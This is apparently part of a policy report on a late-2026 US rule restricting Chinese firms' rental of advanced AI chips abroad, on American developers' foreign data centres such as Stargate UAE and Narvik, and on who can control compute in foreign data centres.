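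"Only once" is also too strong for a licensing system, because BIS can refuse a licence one month and grant one the next in return for a concession. This is why supporters expect the rule to increase American bargaining power. A Chinese company that cannot rent a Blackwell has more use for a licence to buy a chip slightly better than Huawei's. But Washington can't reverse a customer's move to another technology. Once a company has rebuilt its software around Chinese chips, renewed access is worth less to it.

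#### Chinese chips

Some analysts worry that host countries will turn to Chinese suppliers. Operators must pay for the customer checks and lose revenue when they turn tenants away, so suppliers that impose fewer conditions may appeal to them. The stakes could be large, since Tan cites a forecast that South-East Asia's market for rented data-centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

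For now, China has little to offer these operators. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55% to 75% below the H100's, so an operator would need two to four of them to replace one H100. Chinese suppliers are also severely short of chips to export. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre specialist quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, expects some operators to consider Chinese chips but says the chips still need time to mature.

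The rule is more likely to help Chinese chipmakers inside China. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies will build new computing centres with domestic servers next year, even if the work goes more slowly and earns less, because none of them dares fall behind. More orders should speed up the industry's development, but manufacturing capacity limits it in the short run. Garcia Herrero notes that AI chip designers compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and new factories take time to build.

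#### Retaliation

Beijing has retaliated against export controls before and can do so quickly. In 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China's commerce ministry responded to this, and to heavy American tariffs, with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which are used in magnets, motors and weapons. The two governments then suspended these measures in a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and the American defence industry needs them.

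On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS filed the new rule, China's commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The same day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's report of that title (2026). Both outlets are state-owned and are good sources for China's official position. Neither ministry named a specific measure. The statements came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so the ministries may have wanted to keep their options open.

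Supporters of control can reply that Beijing will use its hold on rare earths whenever that suits it, and that Washington needs leverage of its own. But the United States suspended the subsidiary rule in 2025, so Beijing has reason to think that retaliation works. The truce ends on 10 January 2027, and if the two sides negotiate an extension, the remote-access rule could become part of the bargain. If Washington suspended the rule after two months, it would have lost some goodwill and hardly slowed anyone.

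### Who is the customer, and what are the chips doing?

An operator has to know who owns the company that signs the contract. Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed showed that a Singaporean name is little evidence of who that is. Customers can hide behind shell companies, conceal where they are connecting from, or split their work among several providers so that none of them sees the total. An operator can demand ownership documents, but it often can't check them against a public register, and a competitor may ask fewer questions.

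Washington could avoid the problem of nationality by restricting rentals by all foreigners. Tan thinks this would be very damaging because it would reduce revenue and anger other governments. Most customers in Japan or Malaysia have nothing to do with China, and American companies would lose their business too.

It can be even harder to tell what a known customer is doing, which matters because the rule exempts recommendation systems. Without reading the customer's data, an operator can see things like how many chips a job uses, how long it runs, and how much traffic passes between the chips. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, whereas the load from serving users usually rises and falls with the time of day. This difference is only a clue, because in reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates huge numbers of practice answers during training,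 and much of that work looks like inference.

Inspecting the jobs themselves would settle more cases, but it would break the privacy promises that cloud companies use to sell their services. Tan suggests that a control could instead depend on the type of chip, because streaming video and storing files do not require the chips that the United States bars from export. The rule already does this in part, since it covers only advanced chips. Using chip type distinguishes AI from ordinary web services, but it cannot distinguish a chatbot from a recommendation system.

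### How far can BIS and the cloud companies check?

BIS cannot inspect every rental. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that checking hardware exports already stretches the bureau. Most of the work will therefore fall on the companies. Crowell's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a law firm's note on the bill, advises them to expect to verify customers and document each transaction.

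BIS has a strong threat. An operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips cannot risk losing its supplier, and Nvidia and the server makers cannot risk losing their freedom to export. The threat should work well on companies that plan to stay in business for years, but it will work less well on one that has all the chips it needs or was set up for a single deal.

*B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that banks have also started asking data-centre clients who uses their chips, and that Malaysia has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the American rule. Lenders see loan contracts and governments see company registrations, so they may notice things that a chip seller in California would miss.

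Companies that want to comply also need guidance on how to do so. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), another CSIS article, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement while engaging less with industry. A week into a 90-day deadline, one executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence under the new rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

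Tan proposes that BIS review licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models, and that providers audit any customer using more than a set amount of computing power. The present licensing threshold is much lower, and Garcia Herrero says it covers almost any AI data centre. If BIS raised it tenfold, to 120 million TPP, INF Tech's cluster (92 million) would no longer need a licence, but Tencent's clusters in Japan (540 million) and Indonesia (360 million) still would. BIS would have far fewer cases to review, but it would no longer review middle-sized clusters. A developer could try to combine several of these, though training one model across unconnected sites is still difficult.

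### How the market reacted in November and December 2026

Nvidia tightened its own policy before the government did. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the company's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. Unlike the government's limit, this quota is a share, so a neocloud with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what BIS now allows without a licence.

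Three days later, Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead to new restrictions. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) attributes this to three unnamed people. A large Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve capacity, and other companies had contacted data-centre operators. New restrictions did follow, but reserving capacity probably helped little, since the rule's 90-day grace period covers only services that were already running.

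After the rule took effect on 19 November, some sellers went further than it required. They told neoclouds that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report of 26 November that relied on two unnamed people (summarised in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A total refusal makes commercial sense because a seller can't watch how a neocloud's customers change after delivery, and a ban is much easier to put in a contract than a limit of 12 million TPP across linked data centres. As a result, a small Chinese start-up renting 50 chips, which the rule permits, may find nobody willing to serve it.

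Also on 26 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the report relied on three unnamed people and that Nvidia declined to comment. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. Two days later, an unnamed insider told Yicai Global that it was temporary. The pause is better evidence of confusion about the new licences for these countries than of success in restricting Chinese tenants, since it also delays servers for local buyers with no Chinese customers.

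Operators are looking for tenants in the United States and Western Europe, according to Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Jain told Bloomberg that neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region with Chinese customers "have excess capacity", but would not name the sellers or buyers. On Liquid Compute's index, the rent of a B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November (The Business Times, *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, 2026).

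Jain has a commercial interest in the story, because a company that runs an exchange benefits when owners have spare capacity to trade. The rule also cannot explain the whole fall, because the price had already dropped during October. Even at $7.19, it was 58% higher than a year earlier. New B300 orders still take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper cited by Stan. If chips are that scarce, other users should take up most of the capacity that Chinese tenants leave.

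### What would count as success or failure?

BIS says its aim is to prevent circumvention. By that standard, the rule works if large unlicensed rentals to Chinese companies stop, whether or not Chinese AI development slows. For supporters who want to slow Chinese developers, stopping those rentals might not be enough, because the developers could find the chips they need elsewhere.

Rental prices are the earliest sign, but also the easiest to misread. A fall in Asia could mean that Chinese tenants have left, or that Nvidia has shipped more chips. The gap between prices inside and outside China is more informative. Downing's headline gave a Chinese black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack, and by 25 November a B300 server in Shenzhen cost up to $3.4 million, according to Stan. If that server has the usual eight chips, the same money would rent eight B300s for almost seven years at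 the index price. A widening gap would suggest that the rule is keeping Chinese companies away from foreign chips. It would also make smuggling more profitable, and a smuggled chip is worse for Washington than a rented one because no operator can switch it off.

Cancelled leases are more direct evidence. Moonshot's abandoned $150 million deal in Indonesia is an early example, though the account of it also relies on unnamed sources. Deals in Japan are under review, Garcia Herrero writes, and ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under the rule. After a cancellation, the Chinese tenant has probably gone if American cloud companies take the space, but it may still be there if the next tenant is a new company with no known business.

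Licences will be harder to follow, because BIS normally keeps individual applications confidential. If it refuses nearly all of them, the rule amounts to a ban. If it approves many, the rule's effect will depend on the licence conditions, which could include customer audits or limits on training. Many approvals soon after a trade deal would suggest that Washington was using the rule mainly as leverage in negotiations.

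The pace of Chinese model releases is the measure closest to what supporters care about, but it will take the longest to judge. Existing tenants can keep their clusters until mid-February, and a model needs further work after training, so releases before the spring of 2027 will be weak evidence of the rule's effect. Moonshot reportedly expects to slow down considerably without foreign chips. If it and its rivals are still releasing models every six months in late 2027, and those models are as close to the American ones as Kimi K3 was, either the control has failed or rented chips mattered less than both sides thought.

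## How far do American developers depend on data centres abroad?

American developers depend on foreign data centres much less than Chinese developers do. The two best-known foreign projects planned for OpenAI, in Abu Dhabi and northern Norway, did not appear to be running its models as of early December 2026. American cloud companies already have AI chips in many countries, but they do not routinely publish how many chips they have abroad.

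### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centres. Its largest foreign project is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. It says G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

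Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the same milestone on 8 December. The site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before customers move in, and there is no sign yet of a working cluster.

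If G42 and its partners filled the two buildings with GB200 racks, the buildings would hold about 300,000 H100e. That is nearly a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of what all Chinese developers rent abroad. At the full gigawatt, the site would hold about 1.5 million H100e, and more with newer chips.

The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. After Iran attacked targets in the Gulf in 2026, Emirati officials began to revise the plan, and they will now probably spread the later phases across the country. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Electricity could also limit the project. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

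### Norway and Britain

In July 2025, OpenAI announced a data centre near Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives a planned capacity of 230 megawatts, with hopes of adding 290 more, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The builder was Nscale, the British neocloud that also leases chips to Tencent. Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker each expected to own half of the site. OpenAI wanted about half of the 230 megawatts, according to Quartz (2026).

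OpenAI never signed the lease. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the same site (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI still plans to use the Norwegian capacity but will rent it from Microsoft because that costs less (Techzine, *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*).

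ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* names Nscale as the owner and says Microsoft will start renting the added chips in 2027. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that a joint venture between Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, manages the facilities. Once the added chips are running, a question to ChatGPT could be processed on machines owned by a British company, managed by a partly Norwegian joint venture and rented by Microsoft.

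The Narvik data centre is still under construction. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reports that the contractor Hent has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, to be finished in 2027. That is less than half of the 230 megawatts OpenAI announced. The September article still names OpenAI as the customer. This is out of date if it means a direct contract, but OpenAI may yet be the main user through Microsoft.

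Nscale is behind elsewhere too. Only about 25,000 of its 461,000 contracted chips, or about 5%, were active at the end of August, according to *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) in EconoTimes, a small outlet. By mid-October its site at Glomfjord, also in Norway, was six months late. In November, Microsoft turned down an option to more than double one of its Nscale contracts (Seglsten, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, 2026).

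OpenAI has also stepped back from a British project, Stargate UK. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* treats the project as abandoned and says Google will take over Nscale's London data centre. Knobloch's *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway* describes Stargate UK as paused. OpenAI has announced a Stargate project in Argentina, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026).

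### xAI and the cloud companies

In November 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia with Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The two companies also planned to make xAI's chatbot, Grok, available across the kingdom. Nscale's record is a reason not to count these announced megawatts as working chips.

The cloud companies have made similar announcements. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would add 200 megawatts in the UAE through Khazna. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, in October 2025. Amazon agreed with Humain to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged three of Amazon's existing data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Satariano and Wu report that the building boom by American and Chinese companies in Malaysia is straining local resources.

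Anthropic's largest known deal with a foreign operator is for chips in the United States. It agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, according to Digi.no's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Norwegian summary of press reports. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Nscale still lacked committed financing for this project in November 2026. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so some of its foreign customers may be using chips that those companies own abroad.

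The table includes the West Virginia project for contrast.

| Project | Announced power | State in late 2026 | Owner and operator | Kept for the host country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, in a 5 GW campus | Buildings for 200 MW finished, now in commissioning | G42 builds it and operates it with American companies | No final share published |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW | 100 MW under construction, due in 2027 | Nscale owns it; Nscale and Nordkraft manage it | No fixed share known |
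| xAI and Humain, Saudi Arabia | about 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | Humain and xAI are partners | No fixed share known |
| Anthropic, West Virginia | 460 MW | Financing not committed in November | Nscale | Not applicable |

### Are these sites for training or for serving users?

No frontier training run, meaning one that produces a developer's most advanced model, has been documented at any of these foreign sites. The Abu Dhabi site cannot have hosted one yet, and the Narvik buildings are unfinished. The lack of documentation is weaker evidence that none has taken place at the data centres Google, Microsoft and Amazon already run abroad, because developers seldom publish where they trained a model.

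The plans for Abu Dhabi are mostly about serving users. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes the campus as a base for "latency-friendly services" to the surrounding region. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Neither description rules out training, and 300,000 H100e would be over fifty times INF Tech's computing power in Jakarta.

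Narvik is harder to classify, because it is far from most users and its main attraction is cheap power. Such a site would suit training, or inference for people who can wait a fraction of a second longer. Particle.news' *Microsoft Takes Over Norway Stargate Site as OpenAI Reworks Europe Strategy*, an automated news summary, reports that OpenAI paused Stargate UK because of high industrial power costs and uncertain rules on training data. The second reason is weak evidence that OpenAI had planned to train models at the UK site, since those rules would matter much less if the site only answered requests.

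American developers have larger sites for training at home. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a single site will hold about 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The projected total is more than three times the estimate above for the whole gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, although newer chips in New Mexico may explain some of the difference.

### Why build abroad?

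#### Electricity and speed

A data centre needs a large, steady supply of power, and developers often wait years for a grid connection in the United States. OpenAI chose Narvik for its hydropower, cheap energy and cool climate, which reduces the power needed for cooling. The Abu Dhabi campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power.

Foreign grids have queues for capacity too. Fenstad reports that Nscale is waiting for capacity from Statnett, Norway's grid operator, and has applied for a gigawatt for another site in the Helgeland district. If OpenAI did pause its British project partly because of power costs, going abroad did not guarantee cheap electricity either.

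Permits are probably less of an obstacle in Abu Dhabi, where a member of the ruling family controls the builder, Khazna. It finished the first two buildings about 19 months after the two governments unveiled the campus. That is quick for 200 megawatts, but American builders can work about as fast when they have a site and a power supply.

#### Foreign money

A foreign partner can pay for buildings and chips that an American developer would otherwise have to finance. This matters most to OpenAI and Anthropic, which need far more computing power than they could easily buy with their own cash. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

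Foreign partners do not always have the money to build. Nscale's project for Anthropic is worth $44.6 billion, about 43% of the value of all Nscale's contracts, but the company still needs financing for the construction.

#### Nearness to users

Almost half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. A signal in optical fibre takes about 16 milliseconds to cover that distance, and about 60 milliseconds to reach a user 12,000 kilometres from a data centre in Virginia. Serving that user from a data centre in the UAE 3,200 kilometres away would therefore save almost a tenth of a second on the round trip.

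Few users would notice a saving of a tenth of a second when a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer. The saving matters more in spoken conversation, and for an AI agent that exchanges hundreds of messages with a user's computer, it would recur with each exchange. Being close to users is therefore a good reason to put some inference capacity in the Gulf, but it doesn't justify putting 5 gigawatts there.

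#### What the host wants

Governments often want sensitive data to stay in the country, and a local data centre makes that possible. Two people told Reuters that Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as the military's. This suggests the officials expect some of the new capacity to serve their own state.

The UAE also hopes to earn money from AI as it moves its economy away from oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible export (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026)). An American company that wants to sell in such a country may have to build there to be welcome, even if it could serve the same customers from Texas.

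### The American terms for the Gulf

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times. It also promised strict measures against diverting chips, and the two governments said they would strengthen know-your-customer checks. The computing power on the campus is reserved for US hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) and approved cloud providers.

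That last condition limits who may run the chips and sell access to them, but not who may use them. An Emirati ministry can buy computing power from Microsoft or Oracle, and G42 could sell it too if Washington approved G42 as a provider. The published terms leave open how much computing power G42 may control. A draft agreement that became public in May 2025 would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country.

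The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. That many GB300s draw roughly 60 to 70 megawatts, about a third of what the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi can supply. Unless the US government has since approved more for G42, American companies will have to bring most of the chips for those buildings.

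The rule of November 2026 still requires suppliers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The US government therefore keeps control through the supply of chips, even though G42 builds the data centre and the UAE governs the land.

### The limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power American companies could put abroad if they wanted a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, rather than a separate licence for each shipment. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in the same month that the presidents unveiled the campus.

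The Bureau of Industry and Security set three ceilings for an American company with this status. They covered advanced AI chips, measured by TPP:

- at most 50% of its computing power outside the United States;
- at most 25% outside the United States and 18 listed allies;
- at most 7% in any single country that was not on the list.

Norway, Britain and Japan were on the list. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia were not, and neither were Poland and Israel.

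An American cloud company that owned 1 million H100s could have put up to 500,000 of them abroad, and all 500,000 could have gone to Norway. No more than 250,000 could have gone to unlisted countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, such as the UAE. The company would therefore have needed at least four unlisted countries to place all 250,000.

The 7% ceiling would have been a serious obstacle in Abu Dhabi. If one American company owned all the chips in the first two buildings, about 300,000 H100e, it would have needed a worldwide total of at least:

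300,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4.3 million H100e

For the full gigawatt, the total would have been about 21 million H100e. King estimates that the main American chip suppliers sold only about 20 million to all their customers from 2022 to 2025. Even if several American companies had shared the site, the chips there could not have exceeded 7% of what those companies owned between them.

G42 would have faced a different ceiling if it had owned the chips and won approval as a "national" user, a status open to companies from unlisted countries. It could have had 4.27 billion TPP in the UAE by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion in 2027. A GB200 has a TPP of 40,000, so the 2027 ceiling equals about 127,000 chips, or a little over 200 megawatts. The rule would have allowed G42 to fill roughly the two buildings now standing, but not the other 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE.

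#### What counted, and what companies could do there

The percentages covered only chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Rented chips counted towards the owner's total. OpenAI, which mostly rents, could have used a lot of foreign computing power without approaching any limit of its own. Microsoft's rented chips in Narvik would not have counted towards its total either, because Nscale owns them.

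Under a separate condition, a company with this status needed permission to train one of the largest closed models, even in part, outside the United States and the listed allies. The condition covered models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless an openly published model was already as capable. The company could still fine-tune such a model in an unlisted country, using up to a quarter of the original training operations, and answer users' requests from there. An American developer could therefore have trained a frontier model in Norway and run it in Abu Dhabi.

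#### The case for the limits

BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Its main concern was that sending chips or models to any other country, even an ally, increases the risk of theft or diversion.

It therefore tried to keep the biggest clusters and the most valuable models in places where it considered that risk low. People elsewhere could still use the models over a network. BIS set the ceilings for companies like G42 about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought a frontier model would need. The delay would also have given the government time to study each generation of models before the means to build it spread further.

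The percentages limited the total share of chips abroad, which a check on each shipment cannot easily do. An official who judges one data centre at a time may find every one of them safe and still end up with most of the industry's chips abroad.

#### The objections

When BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, it said the requirements would have burdened companies and held back innovation, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The diplomatic complaint is understandable, since an American company could have put no more than 7% of its chips in Poland, a NATO ally, which was the same limit as for Saudi Arabia.

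The focus on ownership was a weakness in the design. If the purpose was to keep frontier training in the United States or close allies, the rules needed to address who could use a cluster and for what. The separate limit on training did so directly. The percentage limits mainly constrained cloud companies, and a developer could have used more foreign chips by renting them from someone else.

A percentage is also a poor measure of danger. Seven percent of a small company's chips might not be enough to train anything important, while 7% of Microsoft's could be a very large cluster. The biggest companies could install more chips in one unlisted country as they grew. And if electricity is available sooner abroad, a limit can delay American developers without making anyone safer.

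The 50% ceiling would probably have changed little at first, because American developers have most of their largest projects at home. The 7% ceiling would have mattered immediately in the Gulf. Washington gained room to negotiate with each government when it dropped the 7% ceiling, but it also gave up a fixed limit that no single deal could exceed.

### How the Chinese case differs

American companies use data centres abroad by choice. OpenAI declined to sign in Narvik, Microsoft turned down its option to expand, and Anthropic placed its largest Nscale contract in West Virginia. Each could compare foreign and American sites on price, power and timing. But a shortage of electricity at home can make a foreign site the only quick option, and some host governments want local capacity as a condition of doing business.

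Tencent and Alibaba cannot make the same comparison, because American law bars them from buying Blackwells for data centres in China. Chinese companies also use foreign capacity to serve users outside China, but they would probably train far more at home if they could buy the chips.

The two groups also depend on Washington in different ways. An American company in Abu Dhabi uses chips that its own government has licensed, partly to strengthen the American AI industry. A Chinese company in Malaysia needs chips whose supply is controlled by a rival government that is trying to slow it down. Moonshot dropped its deal in Indonesia after Washington announced a new rule, whereas OpenAI left Narvik because it found a cheaper way to rent the same capacity.

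If the United States stopped licensing chip exports to the Gulf, American developers would lose some capacity and a good position in a growing market, but they could still install the same chips at home once they found the power for them. A Chinese developer that lost a Blackwell cluster in Malaysia, even if it had enough electricity at home, could not lawfully install those chips in China without an American licence.

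## Who can stop, seize or use computing power in a foreign data centre?

In normal trade, the operator of a foreign data centre can stop a tenant faster than any government can, because it controls the accounts. In a sanctions dispute, the United States has the most power wherever the chips are Nvidia's, although it relies on operators and host governments to act. In a war, a country with no legal claim to a data centre can also shut it down by force. Iranian drones knocked out Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. No host government is known to have taken over a foreign developer's AI chips for its own use.

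### Location, ownership and chip origin

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish between how much AI compute stands on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside. They examined nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips. The 132 were in only 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Nine of the 33 countries had only hardware suited to inference.

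If sovereignty over computing power requires a data centre to be on domestic territory and have a domestic owner, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, a US company, so the European countries look much less independent if chip origin also counts.

The survey covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and three European companies. It leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and telecoms companies such as Indosat, which supply most of the known rentals by Chinese companies. Indonesia would count as sovereign over Indosat's racks in Jakarta by location and ownership, but none of the three levels records a tenant like INF Tech.

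### What each party can do

A host government controls the land, the power connection, the permits and physical entry. It can easily shut down a whole building by cutting the power, but that cuts off every tenant. To remove a single tenant, it has to know who the tenants are. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, as Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

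An operator can close a customer's account remotely in minutes. It also has the hardware and at least some records of what each customer uses. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty largely as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on those decisions. By that definition, an operator often has more sovereignty over a data centre than the host government does.

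The company that owns a data centre may not be the one that operates the chips in it. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the conglomerate YTL. YTL could lock the doors or cut the power, and Speedmatrix could close Alibaba's accounts.

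It is harder to say whether an operator could steal a tenant's model. During training, the model's weights are in the memory of machines the operator controls. The tenant can encrypt its stored files and keep the keys, and recent Nvidia chips can also protect data while processing it. Still, someone with physical control of the servers has a better chance of copying the weights than most other outsiders.

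The operator's home government can exercise power over the data centre through the company. International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, note that the United States and China have both passed laws that make their companies hand over data to the government, wherever the companies store it. The American government could therefore order Oracle to hand over files on its servers in Johor. It would need a different power, such as sanctions law, to make Oracle close an account.

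Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, and estimated how many had American operators. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Another research group's estimate puts 54% of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If investment is a fair guide to capacity, the share within American legal reach is:

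0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

The 76% figure is rough because more than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator. American companies had about 75% of the part with a known operator, and if they had the same share of the rest, the total would be about 89%. But the true share could be lower than 76%, because public information on data centres in China is limited and few of those would have American operators. The data end in 2024, before the Blackwell deals in Jakarta and Japan. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

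The United States can use its control over chip supply to put pressure on operators that American company law does not cover. Every AI project in the sample with information about its chips used American designs. This pressure works slowly, because refusing a licence does not stop a chip that is already running. For now, the United States mostly has to threaten to block the operator's next order. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) lists verifying where chips are and enforcing limits on their use among the open technical problems.

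The developer can leave with its weights, its code and the staff who know how to use them, but it cannot take the chips. While it stays, it has some influence over the operator because it pays rent, and a lot if it rents the whole cluster.

| Party | Normal trade | Sanctions dispute | War |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host government | Grants land, power and permits | Helps to enforce foreign rules, or declines to | Can take over the site, and has to defend it |
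| Operator | Opens and closes accounts | Chooses between the tenant and future chips | Moves customers elsewhere if it has room |
| Operator's home government | Can demand data | Can bar its companies from serving named customers | Can order its companies to leave |
| United States, as chip supplier | Licenses new shipments | Refuses licences and blacklists companies | Can withhold replacements |
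| Developer | Runs jobs and copies weights home | Finishes its runs and looks for another site | Keeps whatever it has stored elsewhere |

In normal trade, governments leave most of these powers unused. The tenant pays, the operator keeps the machines running, and the contract covers most disputes. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. In the suitcase case, the data centre, not a government, asked the Chinese company to put a Malaysian entity on the contract.

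### Ninety days to get a licence

Operators that were already renting large clusters to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get an American licence. Those that don't get one risk losing access to future chips, a penalty that the United States can impose without sending officials into a data centre.

The deadline gives tenants a reason to use their clusters as heavily as possible before it arrives. INF Tech, for example, could complete about four training runs the size of DeepSeek's V3 in ninety days and keep the finished models after losing the cluster.

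The operator has to weigh the rent against the chips it hopes to buy later. At the hourly rates implied by Tencent's contract in Japan, INF Tech's 2,304 chips would bring Indosat roughly $36 million to $61 million a year. A telecoms company that wants to build more AI data centres would probably give up that income to keep its supply of chips.

Banks may force the decision sooner. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". Albert Wong's Asia Times commentary, *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets* (2026), cites a Bloomberg report that global banks had frozen billions of dollars in Asian data-centre loans tied to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. That was less than two weeks after BIS filed the rule.

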